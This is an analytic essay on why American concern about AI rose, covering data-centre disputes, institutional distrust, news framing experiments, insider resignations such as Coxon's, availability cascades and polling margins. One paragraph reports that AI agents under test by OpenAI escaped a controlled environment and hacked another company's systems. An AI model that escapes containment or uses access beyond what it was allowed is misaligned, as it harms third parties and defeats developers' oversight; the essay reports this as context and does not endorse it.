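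Opponents have also stopped or delayed construction. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local disputes, counted 48 projects blocked or delayed in 2025, worth about $156 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia voter support for new data centers collapses to 35 percent*. Platformer reports at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The number of organised opposition groups had doubled to 833. These totals include delayed projects, so they overstate how much construction opponents have permanently prevented.

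On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), citing CNBC and Bloomberg, reports that only one town voted in favour of data centres. Votes are better evidence of conviction than survey answers because they have consequences. But disputes over data centres usually reach the ballot in places where residents are already upset, so the results don't measure national opinion.

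Money is one of the main reasons people give for opposing data centres. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the votes to anger over utility costs and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also mentions local control. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* describes a poll in which support for a local data centre halved if it would add $10 to monthly energy bills. With an extra $25 a month, 48% of those who had been open to a project said they would oppose it. The poll shows that people care about bills, but because the increases were hypothetical, it can't show how much real ones have changed opinion.

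Direct experience of data centres can explain only a small part of the national change. Most Americans don't live near one, and few can have had one built nearby during the four months in which Annenberg found a 12-point rise in opposition. The rise was also widespread, at 12 points among Democrats, 15 among Republicans, and 11 or 12 among non-users, light users and heavy users of AI. In Virginia, which already has many data centres, support for new ones had dropped to 35%. That is no lower than the national figures for 2026, although the comparison is rough because the questions differed.

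What people hear about data centres is therefore a more likely cause of the recent rise in concern than what they see near home. In January 2026, Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026) found that 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centres thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. However, people who already disliked data centres may have sought out more news about them.

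### From the building to the technology, or the reverse

Opposition to data centres might make people more negative about AI in general. Someone who joins a campaign over electricity prices may come to distrust the companies behind the project, and then their products. Alternatively, people who already fear AI might oppose data centres because they can stop a building. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) makes the second argument. Residents have little influence over the release of a new AI model, but a data centre needs local permits.

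Annenberg's repeat interviews are the best test of the first possibility, that opposition to data centres turns into pessimism about AI. Over four months, opposition to local data centres rose sharply among the people interviewed twice, but their expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed.

Opposition to data centres may have spread to views of AI more slowly, or to narrower questions, such as AI's effect on the environment. Pew found this worry rising among young adults in October. In Annenberg's summer survey, 67% of adults under 30 expected environmental harm, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over, and the young were also the most opposed to local data centres. That would fit opposition to data centres leading to environmental worry about AI, but people who care about the environment could have reached both opinions separately.

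Pessimism about AI did not grow between the two Annenberg surveys, so growing pessimism can't have caused the rise in opposition to data centres. Existing unease about AI could still have caused it, once local disputes gave people something to oppose. An experiment by the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), a project at the University of Virginia, supports this idea. Researchers compared reactions to data centres with reactions to warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. They concluded that people judged the other facilities on their own merits but judged data centres by their views of the AI industry. The institute's summary gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much of the opposition this accounts for.

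The results of an earlier poll look more like ordinary opposition to industrial buildings. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes the poll, which scored support for a nearby project from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. Data centres scored 0.51, below car factories at 0.57 and warehouses at 0.61, and well above petrochemical plants at 0.37. Gallup later found more opposition to data centres than to nuclear plants, and physical danger is unlikely to have been the reason. Concern about bills could explain that difference without any reference to AI, since data centres consume electricity while nuclear plants supply it.

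Heavy AI users are much less pessimistic about AI than non-users, but their opposition to a data centre was only 4 points lower. It therefore seems more likely that people object to the local costs or to the companies than to AI as a technology. Even daily chatbot users may resent how these companies acquire land and power.

### Older distrust of companies and government

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued during a dispute in August 2026 that Americans distrusted large companies and the government long before AI, and that AI merely gave them a new reason (Willison, 2026). Local disputes provide some examples of this distrust. Roytburg (2025), reporting on opposition in Republican areas, quotes a comparison with the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century period of vast industrial fortunes. Common Dreams cites complaints that developers had local officials sign secrecy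 agreements.

If distrust of institutions drives concern about AI, people and countries with little trust in institutions should be more worried about AI than similar ones with more trust. Slow-growing distrust can't by itself produce a rapid rise in concern, so there should also have been a sudden loss of trust or a new event that distrustful people interpreted negatively.

Comparisons between countries offer some support for a link between distrust of government and negative views of AI. Of the countries in the Ipsos surveys, the United States had the lowest trust in its government to regulate AI, and Americans were also unusually negative about the technology. But the United States differs from the others in many ways, and one country isn't enough to establish the link.

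Distrust explains the timing of changes in concern less well. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI rose from 73% in April 2025 to 76% in March 2026, which may be due to chance. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. In the National AI Opinion Monitor, anger rose by 11 points while overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46%. Democrats and Republicans did, however, swap places as the more confident party. In Gallup's figures since 2023, trust in businesses has risen but perceived harm has barely changed.

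A sudden collapse of trust therefore did not drive the national figures. Distrust could still have amplified concern by making people more inclined to believe bad news about AI and to doubt companies' reassurances.

Young adults may be an exception, because their trust in businesses fell as their concern rose. In a CNBC poll of Americans aged 18 to 34, also reported by Common Dreams, more than two-thirds distrusted each of seven technology executives to expand the use of AI responsibly. But Gallup found that young adults had become more sceptical on several measures at once, including AI's effect on jobs, so their distrust may have caused their concern, resulted from it, or shared a cause with it.

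The way researchers measure trust makes it hard to tell whether distrust of institutions causes concern about AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, measured trust in government with questions about its competence to manage and regulate AI. People who think AI is dangerous will tend to doubt that anyone can control it, so the questions themselves partly create the link between that measure and perceived risk. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, avoided this problem by asking 1,330 American adults about their trust in science generally, and list it among the main factors associated with concern about AI. But trust in science is not the same as trust in companies or government, and a single survey can't show which attitude came first. A stronger test would measure people's trust in institutions before they form an opinion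 about AI, then see who becomes worried.

People's policy preferences are also hard to reconcile with a general rejection of institutions. In Pew's February survey, two-thirds of Americans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly (The Next Web, 2026). Yet most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% in Annenberg's summer survey said it had done too much. Many Americans evidently want more regulation from a government they expect to regulate badly, perhaps because they trust unsupervised companies even less.

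## News coverage and the framing of AI

Few Americans live near a data centre or have lost work to AI, so most must learn about its harms from someone else, often a journalist. News coverage could raise concern through its amount (agenda-setting) or its framing. In practice the two overlap, because if journalists publish twice as many stories about AI without changing the mix, readers also see twice as many alarming ones.

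News coverage has not made AI a leading issue for most American voters. Most adults in Annenberg's 2026 surveys had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but few voters in The Argument's poll put it among their top two issues. AI competes with constant news about prices and health care, and it might have ranked even lower without the coverage it received.

### Which harms journalists write about

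Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. The articles came from news sites in 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that described a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects by type. The table shows the share of those 16,312 articles that mentioned each type. One article could mention several.

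| Type of harm | All countries | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, the economy, deception, political manipulation) | 50.6% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health, loss of creativity) | 14.2% | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| Content safety (abusive, sexual or violent material) | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
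| Existential | 7.2% | 6.7% | 9.0% |

Economic harms alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles. Existential risk appeared in about 1,200, less than 3% of all those the researchers collected. Journalists therefore wrote far more about everyday harms than about extinction. However, the number of articles doesn't measure their prominence, and one front-page story about a warning from famous scientists may reach more people than dozens of minor items.

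Environmental harm appeared in only 1.9% of the articles. By October 2026, Pew had found one of its sharpest rises in pessimism on this subject. But the articles were published before most of the disputes over data centres, so they can't show whether coverage grew before public worry did.

The sample also leaves out articles behind paywalls and everything in other languages. The researchers classified 1,060 harms by hand and found that GPT-4o had put 14.6% of them in a plainly wrong category. Errors of that size would not erase the large differences between types of harm, but they might account for the smaller differences between regions.

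An outlet's politics affects which harms its readers hear about. Among articles on AI's harms, 9.1% of those in right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk and 0.7% mentioned environmental harm, compared with 6.8% and 2.4% in left-wing outlets. Outlets near the political centre reported less on almost every type of harm. In a later study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental harms. They also summarise earlier studies of the British press, which reached conflicting conclusions about whether coverage there divides along political lines.

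If Americans simply absorbed these emphases, conservatives and liberals would worry about different harms, though not necessarily to different degrees. There was little sign of a strong partisan media effect by 2025. In a study of how Americans see scientists, political ideology and patterns of media exposure predicted views of climate scientists much better than views of AI scientists. Dror Walter, the study's lead author, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

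### Tone by country and over time

North American news is unusually negative, both about AI and about other subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared articles published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models judged the tone of each article and the lesson it conveyed. The sample included 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 that turned up in the same search but were mainly about something else.

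Piper and Pearman estimate that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were even more negative, at 41%. North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to convey a cautionary lesson, a gap that shrank to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. That adjustment may remove too much, because warning about AI is part of what makes an article negative. The comparison with articles on other subjects is better evidence that much of the negativity is common to North American journalism in general.

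The gloomy tone of American news might help explain why Americans are more negative about AI than people elsewhere. It can't explain why they became much more concerned in 2023, because that tone was not new. Nervousness about AI also rose across the countries Ipsos surveyed, where journalists have different habits. A worldwide surge in AI news fits the 2023 rise better than any national difference in tone.

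The tone of AI coverage has changed in different ways for different subjects. According to Piper and Pearman's review of earlier research, the press wrote more about productivity than about ethics or regulation before chatbots, and later became more negative. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises an analysis of 30 years of *The New York Times* that found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hope for benefits in areas such as health care. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a study of headlines from around the world that found most were neutral, but more were negative than positive.

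Health coverage is an exception to the growing negativity. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024. Their tone was positive and became more so. Yet young Americans have grown more pessimistic since 2022 about AI's effect on patients' health, which is hard to explain if people just adopt the tone of what they read and watch. Some of that pessimism may have developed after 2024, or spread from news about AI in other fields.

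### Whether stories of extinction distract from present harms

Critics of existential-risk warnings often argue that the warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 (May) 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) 4,800 Americans.

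Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about immediate risks and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. All participants then rated statements about AI's possible effects. "Capability" questions asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Because that wording mixes several ideas, participants in Studies 2 and 3 also rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

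The table shows how people who read the existential-risk headlines differed from the control group. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi also reported P values adjusted for the number of tests, because they had registered 69 hypotheses and three or four would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if all were false.

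| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
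| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Ratings fell in only one of the other rows, though they should have fallen across those rows if the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In Study 3, participants rated existential risks well below immediate ones for capability and likelihood, and about equal to them for impact.

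Study 3 found no statistically significant fall in ratings of immediate harm, but such a result can still hide a real effect. Its P values imply 95% confidence intervals that reach down to between −0.1 and −0.2 on the three ten-point ratings. A fall of more than about a fifth of a point is therefore unlikely, which makes this null result fairly informative. The 0.42-point fall in Study 2 differs from the Study 3 result by more than chance would usually produce. It could reflect the British participants or the design of Study 2, in which each person rated only one statement of each type.

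The experiments don't test everything critics mean by distraction. Participants rated each harm separately and could give them all the top score, but an editor with one front page or a legislator with time for one hearing has to choose. Stories about extinction could take space from stories about discrimination even if no reader becomes less worried about discrimination. The ratings in the table also measure beliefs about harms rather than worry or salience.

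Some commentators drew stronger conclusions from the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated it as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

### Reading about benefits or risks

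Other experiments have tested whether the news can change people's overall judgement of AI. In May 2024, American researchers ran one with about 3,000 adults from an opt-in panel, and *Science Communication* published the study in 2025. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group of 1,330 read nothing else, 829 people read a mock news article about AI's benefits, and 877 read one about its risks. Both articles were a little over 400 words long and covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, public safety and education. The table shows the differences from the control group on seven-point scales.

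| Answer | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no significant effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | no significant effect | +0.31 |

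In the experiment, bad news had at least twice the effect of good news. If that holds elsewhere, a newspaper that gave equal space to benefits and risks would still make its readers more negative about AI. The article about risks also slightly reduced confidence that science solves problems rather than creating new ones. Some of the distrust that accompanies concern about AI may therefore result from alarming news rather than cause the concern.

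These effects are probably larger than they would be among ordinary readers. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group, which had no article to read, was more than 50% larger than either article group. If the removals caused that imbalance, the remaining readers were unusually patient and may have differed from the control group in other ways too.

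Shorter texts have had much weaker effects. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes a March 2020 experiment in which a probability sample of 1,936 Americans saw one sentence about AI solving the world's problems, one about AI possibly ending humanity, both, or neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the alarming one. That gap is about 4.5% of the scale, while the gap in support in the experiment with full-length articles was 15%. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no sentence, whose average was 2.50.

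People can also recognise an article's slant without changing their minds much. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave 1,151 Germans a short newspaper item about robots that work alongside people in factories. The item presented the robots favourably or unfavourably, and dealt with accidents, jobs or workers' autonomy. Readers rated the favourable and unfavourable items very differently for how positive and how frightening they were, but their opinions of the robots hardly differed. On scales converted to run from 0 to 100, people who read a favourable item rated the robots' safety 5.6 points higher, their benefits 2 points higher and their overall value 3.2 points higher.

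The unfavourable items may also have changed how people weighed risks against benefits. Among those who read them, perceived benefits had less influence on overall opinion when perceived risks were high, while in the other group risks and benefits affected it independently. Bad news may therefore make later good news less persuasive even when it barely changes people's average opinion. Brauner and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so they could not tell which version of the items had changed people's views.

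### From an experiment to everyday news

Hoes and Gilardi's participants saw five existential-risk headlines in one sitting. In the 27-country sample, a reader choosing articles on AI's harms at random would have to read about 70 to find five that mentioned existential risk. Readers presumably saw much more of this coverage than usual in weeks such as the end of May 2023, when the extinction statement appeared. But on most days, most readers see far less of it than the participants did.

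All of these experiments measured opinions right after participants finished reading, and the effects may fade within weeks, as they did in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. Nobody has tested on a national scale whether such effects last, accumulate or wear off with repeated news. Brauner and colleagues call this an open question.

Everyday news also contains opposing messages, and experiments have found different effects when people get both. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, people who read both the hopeful and the alarming sentence were about as supportive of AI as those who read neither, which suggests the two cancelled out. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the balanced statement raised demand for political intervention, so the bad news seems to have outweighed the good. But the experiments measured different outcomes, and people can like AI and still want politicians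 to act. A single sentence may also be too weak to show which message has more effect.

People also choose their own news. Experiments remove that choice by assigning articles at random, so they measure an article's effect on people who would never have opened it as well as on eager readers. Outside experiments, alarming stories may change few minds if most of their readers are already alarmed. But a widely shared story could change more minds, because it reaches people who don't normally follow technology.

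The weakest tests of media messages have no comparison group. *Paper Summary* reports on an earlier study in which 500 Americans and Dutch people estimated the likelihood of extinction before and after seeing media items about existential risk. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% raised their estimates. The study counted every increase as an effect and ignored decreases, but people often give slightly different numbers when asked twice. Campaigners have also run message tests, including one with 1,063 people reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025).

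### Film and online video

Films about murderous machines are much older than the recent rise in concern, so they can't have caused it alone, but they might influence how people interpret the news. Bingaman and colleagues tested this by pairing alarming or hopeful sentences about AI with pictures. Images of menacing film characters, including a Terminator robot, had no clear effect by themselves. Support for AI was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw those images with the alarming sentence. It was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. However, each of the sixteen combinations had only about 120 people, and comparing the two extremes exaggerates the typical effect.

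Experts who work on AI and its public image tend to attribute more influence to films. Those interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Hollywood and science fiction dominate popular ideas about AI and may distract from current problems. This is informed opinion, and the interviewers did not measure any effect on audiences.

The available evidence doesn't yet support the hypothesis that online video matters more for young adults, whose concern rose after 2024 while the national figure stayed flat. Zhou and colleagues found that TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models in health focused less on risks than news articles did. Their data cover only health and end in December 2024, before most of the rise in young adults' concern and before the campaigns in which advocacy groups paid video creators.

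### Whether coverage moves before opinion

Researchers rarely measure changes in news coverage and public opinion together. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 publications on attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% used surveys, 12.4% used survey experiments and 3.2% used analyses of the news.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares Swiss surveys from 2022 and 2023, a period of extensive reporting on AI in the country. Acceptance of AI fell, people wanted more human control over it, and the changes differed between language regions. The study suggests that differences in news framing explain part of this regional variation. The idea is promising because people in different regions share a national government but follow different media. But the study did not analyse what the media in each region had published, so regional differences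 in culture or work could also be responsible.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, examined how people's news use predicts the way they frame AI. Prediction alone doesn't show that the news shaped their framing, because people may choose news that fits the ideas they already have.

Public concern could also influence news coverage. Editors notice what readers click on, and polls showing that people are worried about AI become news stories. This probably happened with data centres, where voters had turned against local projects by December 2025, before the polls that drew the most attention to the change. It is less likely to explain how the 2023 rise in concern began, because ChatGPT was already a major story when Pew found concern unchanged in December 2022, and concern rose only in the following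 months.

Comparing weekly counts of AI stories with weekly polls would show whether coverage or concern tends to change first. Even then, a dramatic event could affect both, as the widely reported warnings of September 2026 may have done. A stronger test would compare similar places where local media gave the same event very different amounts of coverage.

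## Warnings from AI company insiders and reported incidents

Since 2023, researchers at leading AI companies have repeatedly resigned or spoken out to warn that AI could lead to catastrophe. If these warnings drive public concern, polls should show concern rising soon after the warnings that reached the most people.

### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least five notable resignations or joint statements over safety since 2023. The table lists them, along with the extinction statement of May 2023. The last column gives the number of views on the social network X, where available.

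| Date | Who gave the warning | Main message | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, on leaving Google | Human-level AI may arrive much sooner than expected and could be catastrophic | – |
| May 2023 | Researchers and executives who signed the extinction statement | The risk of extinction from AI is comparable to pandemics and nuclear war | – |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI | Safety has become less important than new products | 6.1 million |
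| Feb 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, on leaving Anthropic | The world is in peril | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jul 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | The US government should support tools for deliberately pacing AI development | – |
| Sep 2026 | Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic | Companies are gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence | Over 150 million in two days |

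Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted his resignation on 8 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, not that it was fake. He wrote that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

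The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As The Next Web points out, his estimate was a personal judgement about an unprecedented event, and many serious researchers put the chance far lower.

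PBS News Hour reported that the post had more than 70 million views about a day after it appeared, and Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September. That is about 25 times the figure for Leike's post and 150 times the figure for Sharma's. But X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people read it, and many of them were outside the United States. View counts also can't measure the reach of the other warnings, because Hinton gave his in an interview with *The New York Times*, and the extinction statement and the July letter were signed documents.

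Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. Both complained that companies were neglecting safety, but Coxon was much blunter. Leike criticized one company's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That claim can frighten readers who know nothing about AI companies, so the wording alone may explain part of the difference in reach.

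### Why Coxon's post spread so widely

Fame can't explain this. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, while Hinton is a Nobel laureate and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in the same month as Leike, was its co-founder and chief scientist.

Support from Coxon's colleagues probably helped. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes his warning as "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger had backed it. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported his account. Their support made it harder to dismiss him as a junior employee with a grievance. Insiders had endorsed warnings before, however. Company executives signed the extinction statement, and Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July letter. Hubinger's post was more unusual because a serving research leader gave a number and admitted that his employer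 had no plan. Hourly view counts would show whether Coxon's post began to spread widely before or after Hubinger's.

Coxon also gave up money by leaving. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he resigned two months before he would have gained full ownership of his Anthropic shares, although he kept his stake in OpenAI. Giving up that money may have made him more credible, but it can't explain the post's initial spread, because the post already had more than 115 million views by the time of the report.

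Lichtenberg's main explanation is that anger about data centres had prepared the public for the message. When Hinton and Leike resigned, data centres were barely a political issue. Lichtenberg dates the turn in public opinion to February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's resignation. But voters had already turned against local data centres by December 2025, and Sharma's post two months later drew only about a million views.

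Recent incidents may have made the danger of losing control of AI easier to imagine. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and hacked into another company's systems, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Earlier warnings had been about hypothetical events, but people could now point to a case in which AI systems had done something their developer did not intend and did not immediately notice.

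The July letter is the most useful comparison for testing these explanations. It appeared soon after the incident, when the public was already hostile to data centres, and it had far more support from insiders than Coxon did. Yet Lichtenberg finds that neither the letter nor any earlier warning produced as quick and bipartisan a political response as Coxon's warning did. Public hostility, a recent incident and endorsement were therefore not enough, even together, to produce such a response. The letter lacked a personal story and a blunt prediction of death, and chance may also explain some of the difference.

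### How an availability cascade works

An availability cascade is a process in which a belief spreads because repetition makes it seem more plausible. Lichtenberg takes the idea from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein and applies it to Coxon's post. The process has several steps:

1. Someone expresses a belief publicly, for example that AI could kill everyone.
2. People who hear it find the danger easier to bring to mind. They tend to judge dangers that come to mind easily as more likely.
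3. Some of them repeat the belief, and journalists report that people are talking about it.
4. More people hear it, often from several sources, and the same thing happens to them.

According to a sceptical article by The Daily Wire (2026), *Variety*, *TIME* and NBC News all covered Coxon's post, and Fox News interviewed him. These outlets all repeated the same original claim, though they may seem like independent sources. Someone who saw the warning in all four had seen only one new piece of testimony, plus whatever his colleagues added.

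A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, so neither the cascade nor the size of Coxon's audience is evidence of whether he was right. Lichtenberg also describes a related process, the information cascade, in which people set aside their own judgement because so many others have already endorsed a view. Either process can start with a chance event, such as a well-known account sharing a post early.

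Chance could matter so much because small differences in how often people share a post can produce enormous differences in its reach. If a post begins with 100,000 views and every 100 views lead to shares that bring 90 more, each round is smaller than the last, and the total comes to 100,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 1 million. If every 100 views bring 98.4 more, the total is about 6 million. If they bring 99.93 more, it is over 140 million. Real posts don't spread this neatly, but the example shows why a post with 150 times the views doesn't need a cause 150 times as strong.

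The cascade explanation is hard to test because it fits almost any warning that spreads and cannot be used to predict which warnings will. It also combines easily with the other explanations, since people who already dislike AI companies are more likely to pass on bad news about them. But a cascade of belief should change what people think as well as what they share, and polls can measure changes in opinion.

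### Concern after the earlier warnings

Concern about extinction does not seem to have risen after the warnings of May 2023. In early April that year, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question in November, the figure was 43%. The margin of error for the change is about 2.3 points before allowing for weighting, so concern may have fallen slightly. It could also have risen in the early summer and faded by November.

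This makes it less likely that Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement caused most of the rise in general concern that Pew found in 2023. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of existential harm more than ratings of immediate harm. So if the warnings of May 2023 had alarmed the public, concern about extinction should have been among the first to rise. But the Future of Life Institute's letter appeared shortly before YouGov's April survey and could have raised concern before YouGov first measured it.

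The resignations at OpenAI in May 2024 had no visible effect on national opinion either. Pew's measure of general concern barely changed between the summer before and the summer after. By the end of 2024, only 36% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, according to a survey of 1,110 adults described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* The question was almost the same as YouGov's, but differences between the surveys could account for part of the fall since 2023.

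In Britain, too, people still thought more about AI's everyday effects than about extinction after the first warnings. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports a survey from November 2023, when the British government was hosting an international summit on AI safety. When asked about AI, 50% of Britons said they thought first of its impact on things like jobs and society, while 18% thought first of the risk to humanity's survival. Both figures were about the same as in YouGov's previous survey.

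### Polls before and after Coxon's resignation

Coxon's post should be a better test because so many people heard about it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, twelve days after the post, 69% of respondents said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Some of that news was about company heads, several of whom publicly called for a slowdown that month. Polls from late September therefore cannot separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of the rest of the episode.

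In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% of respondents said that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. Reuters called this a new high, but the series had begun only in March. The September poll interviewed 1,277 adults. If the August poll was the same size, the formula for a change between two polls gives:

margin = 1.96 × √[ (0.39 × 0.61)/1,277 + (0.36 × 0.64)/1,277 ] ≈ 0.038

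The margin of error on the change is 3.8 points, so the 3-point rise could be due to chance. If opinion had not changed, two such polls would still differ by 3 points or more about 12% of the time. The size of the August sample matters little here. Reuters/Ipsos polls in 2026 have ranged from 1,271 people in a May survey (Ipsos, 2026) to 4,531 in a June poll (reported by Volcovici and Lange). Even with 4,531 people in August, the margin would be 3.0 points before weighting, about the same as the rise.

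Opinion may still have changed. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. A 7-point national rise would require about a tenth of the people who had followed the news to change their minds, if nobody else did. The poll therefore rules out a mass change of opinion, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. To detect a 3-point rise, Reuters and Ipsos would have needed about 2,000 people in each poll.

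Opinion about the speed of AI development also shows no clear jump. In a July poll for *The Economist*, YouGov found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 24% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. The corresponding AP-NORC figures from late September were 64%, 27% and 8% (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Among people who gave an opinion, the share answering "too fast" was about 71% in July and 65% in September. Different pollsters asked the questions, so the fall means little, but a large rise should still have been visible. Pew's October survey found more worry about the pace of AI, but Pew's surveys are months apart, so it is hard to link the change to one event in September.

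Several other polls from September found widespread fear but have no directly comparable result from August. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The British firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that this total included 17% who called the outcome "almost certain".

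Majorities like these in polls taken just after a warning are weak evidence that the warning had any effect, because polls had found similar figures years earlier. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported, before the extinction statement, that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. The two polls used different wording, so they can't show that opinion stayed flat for three years.

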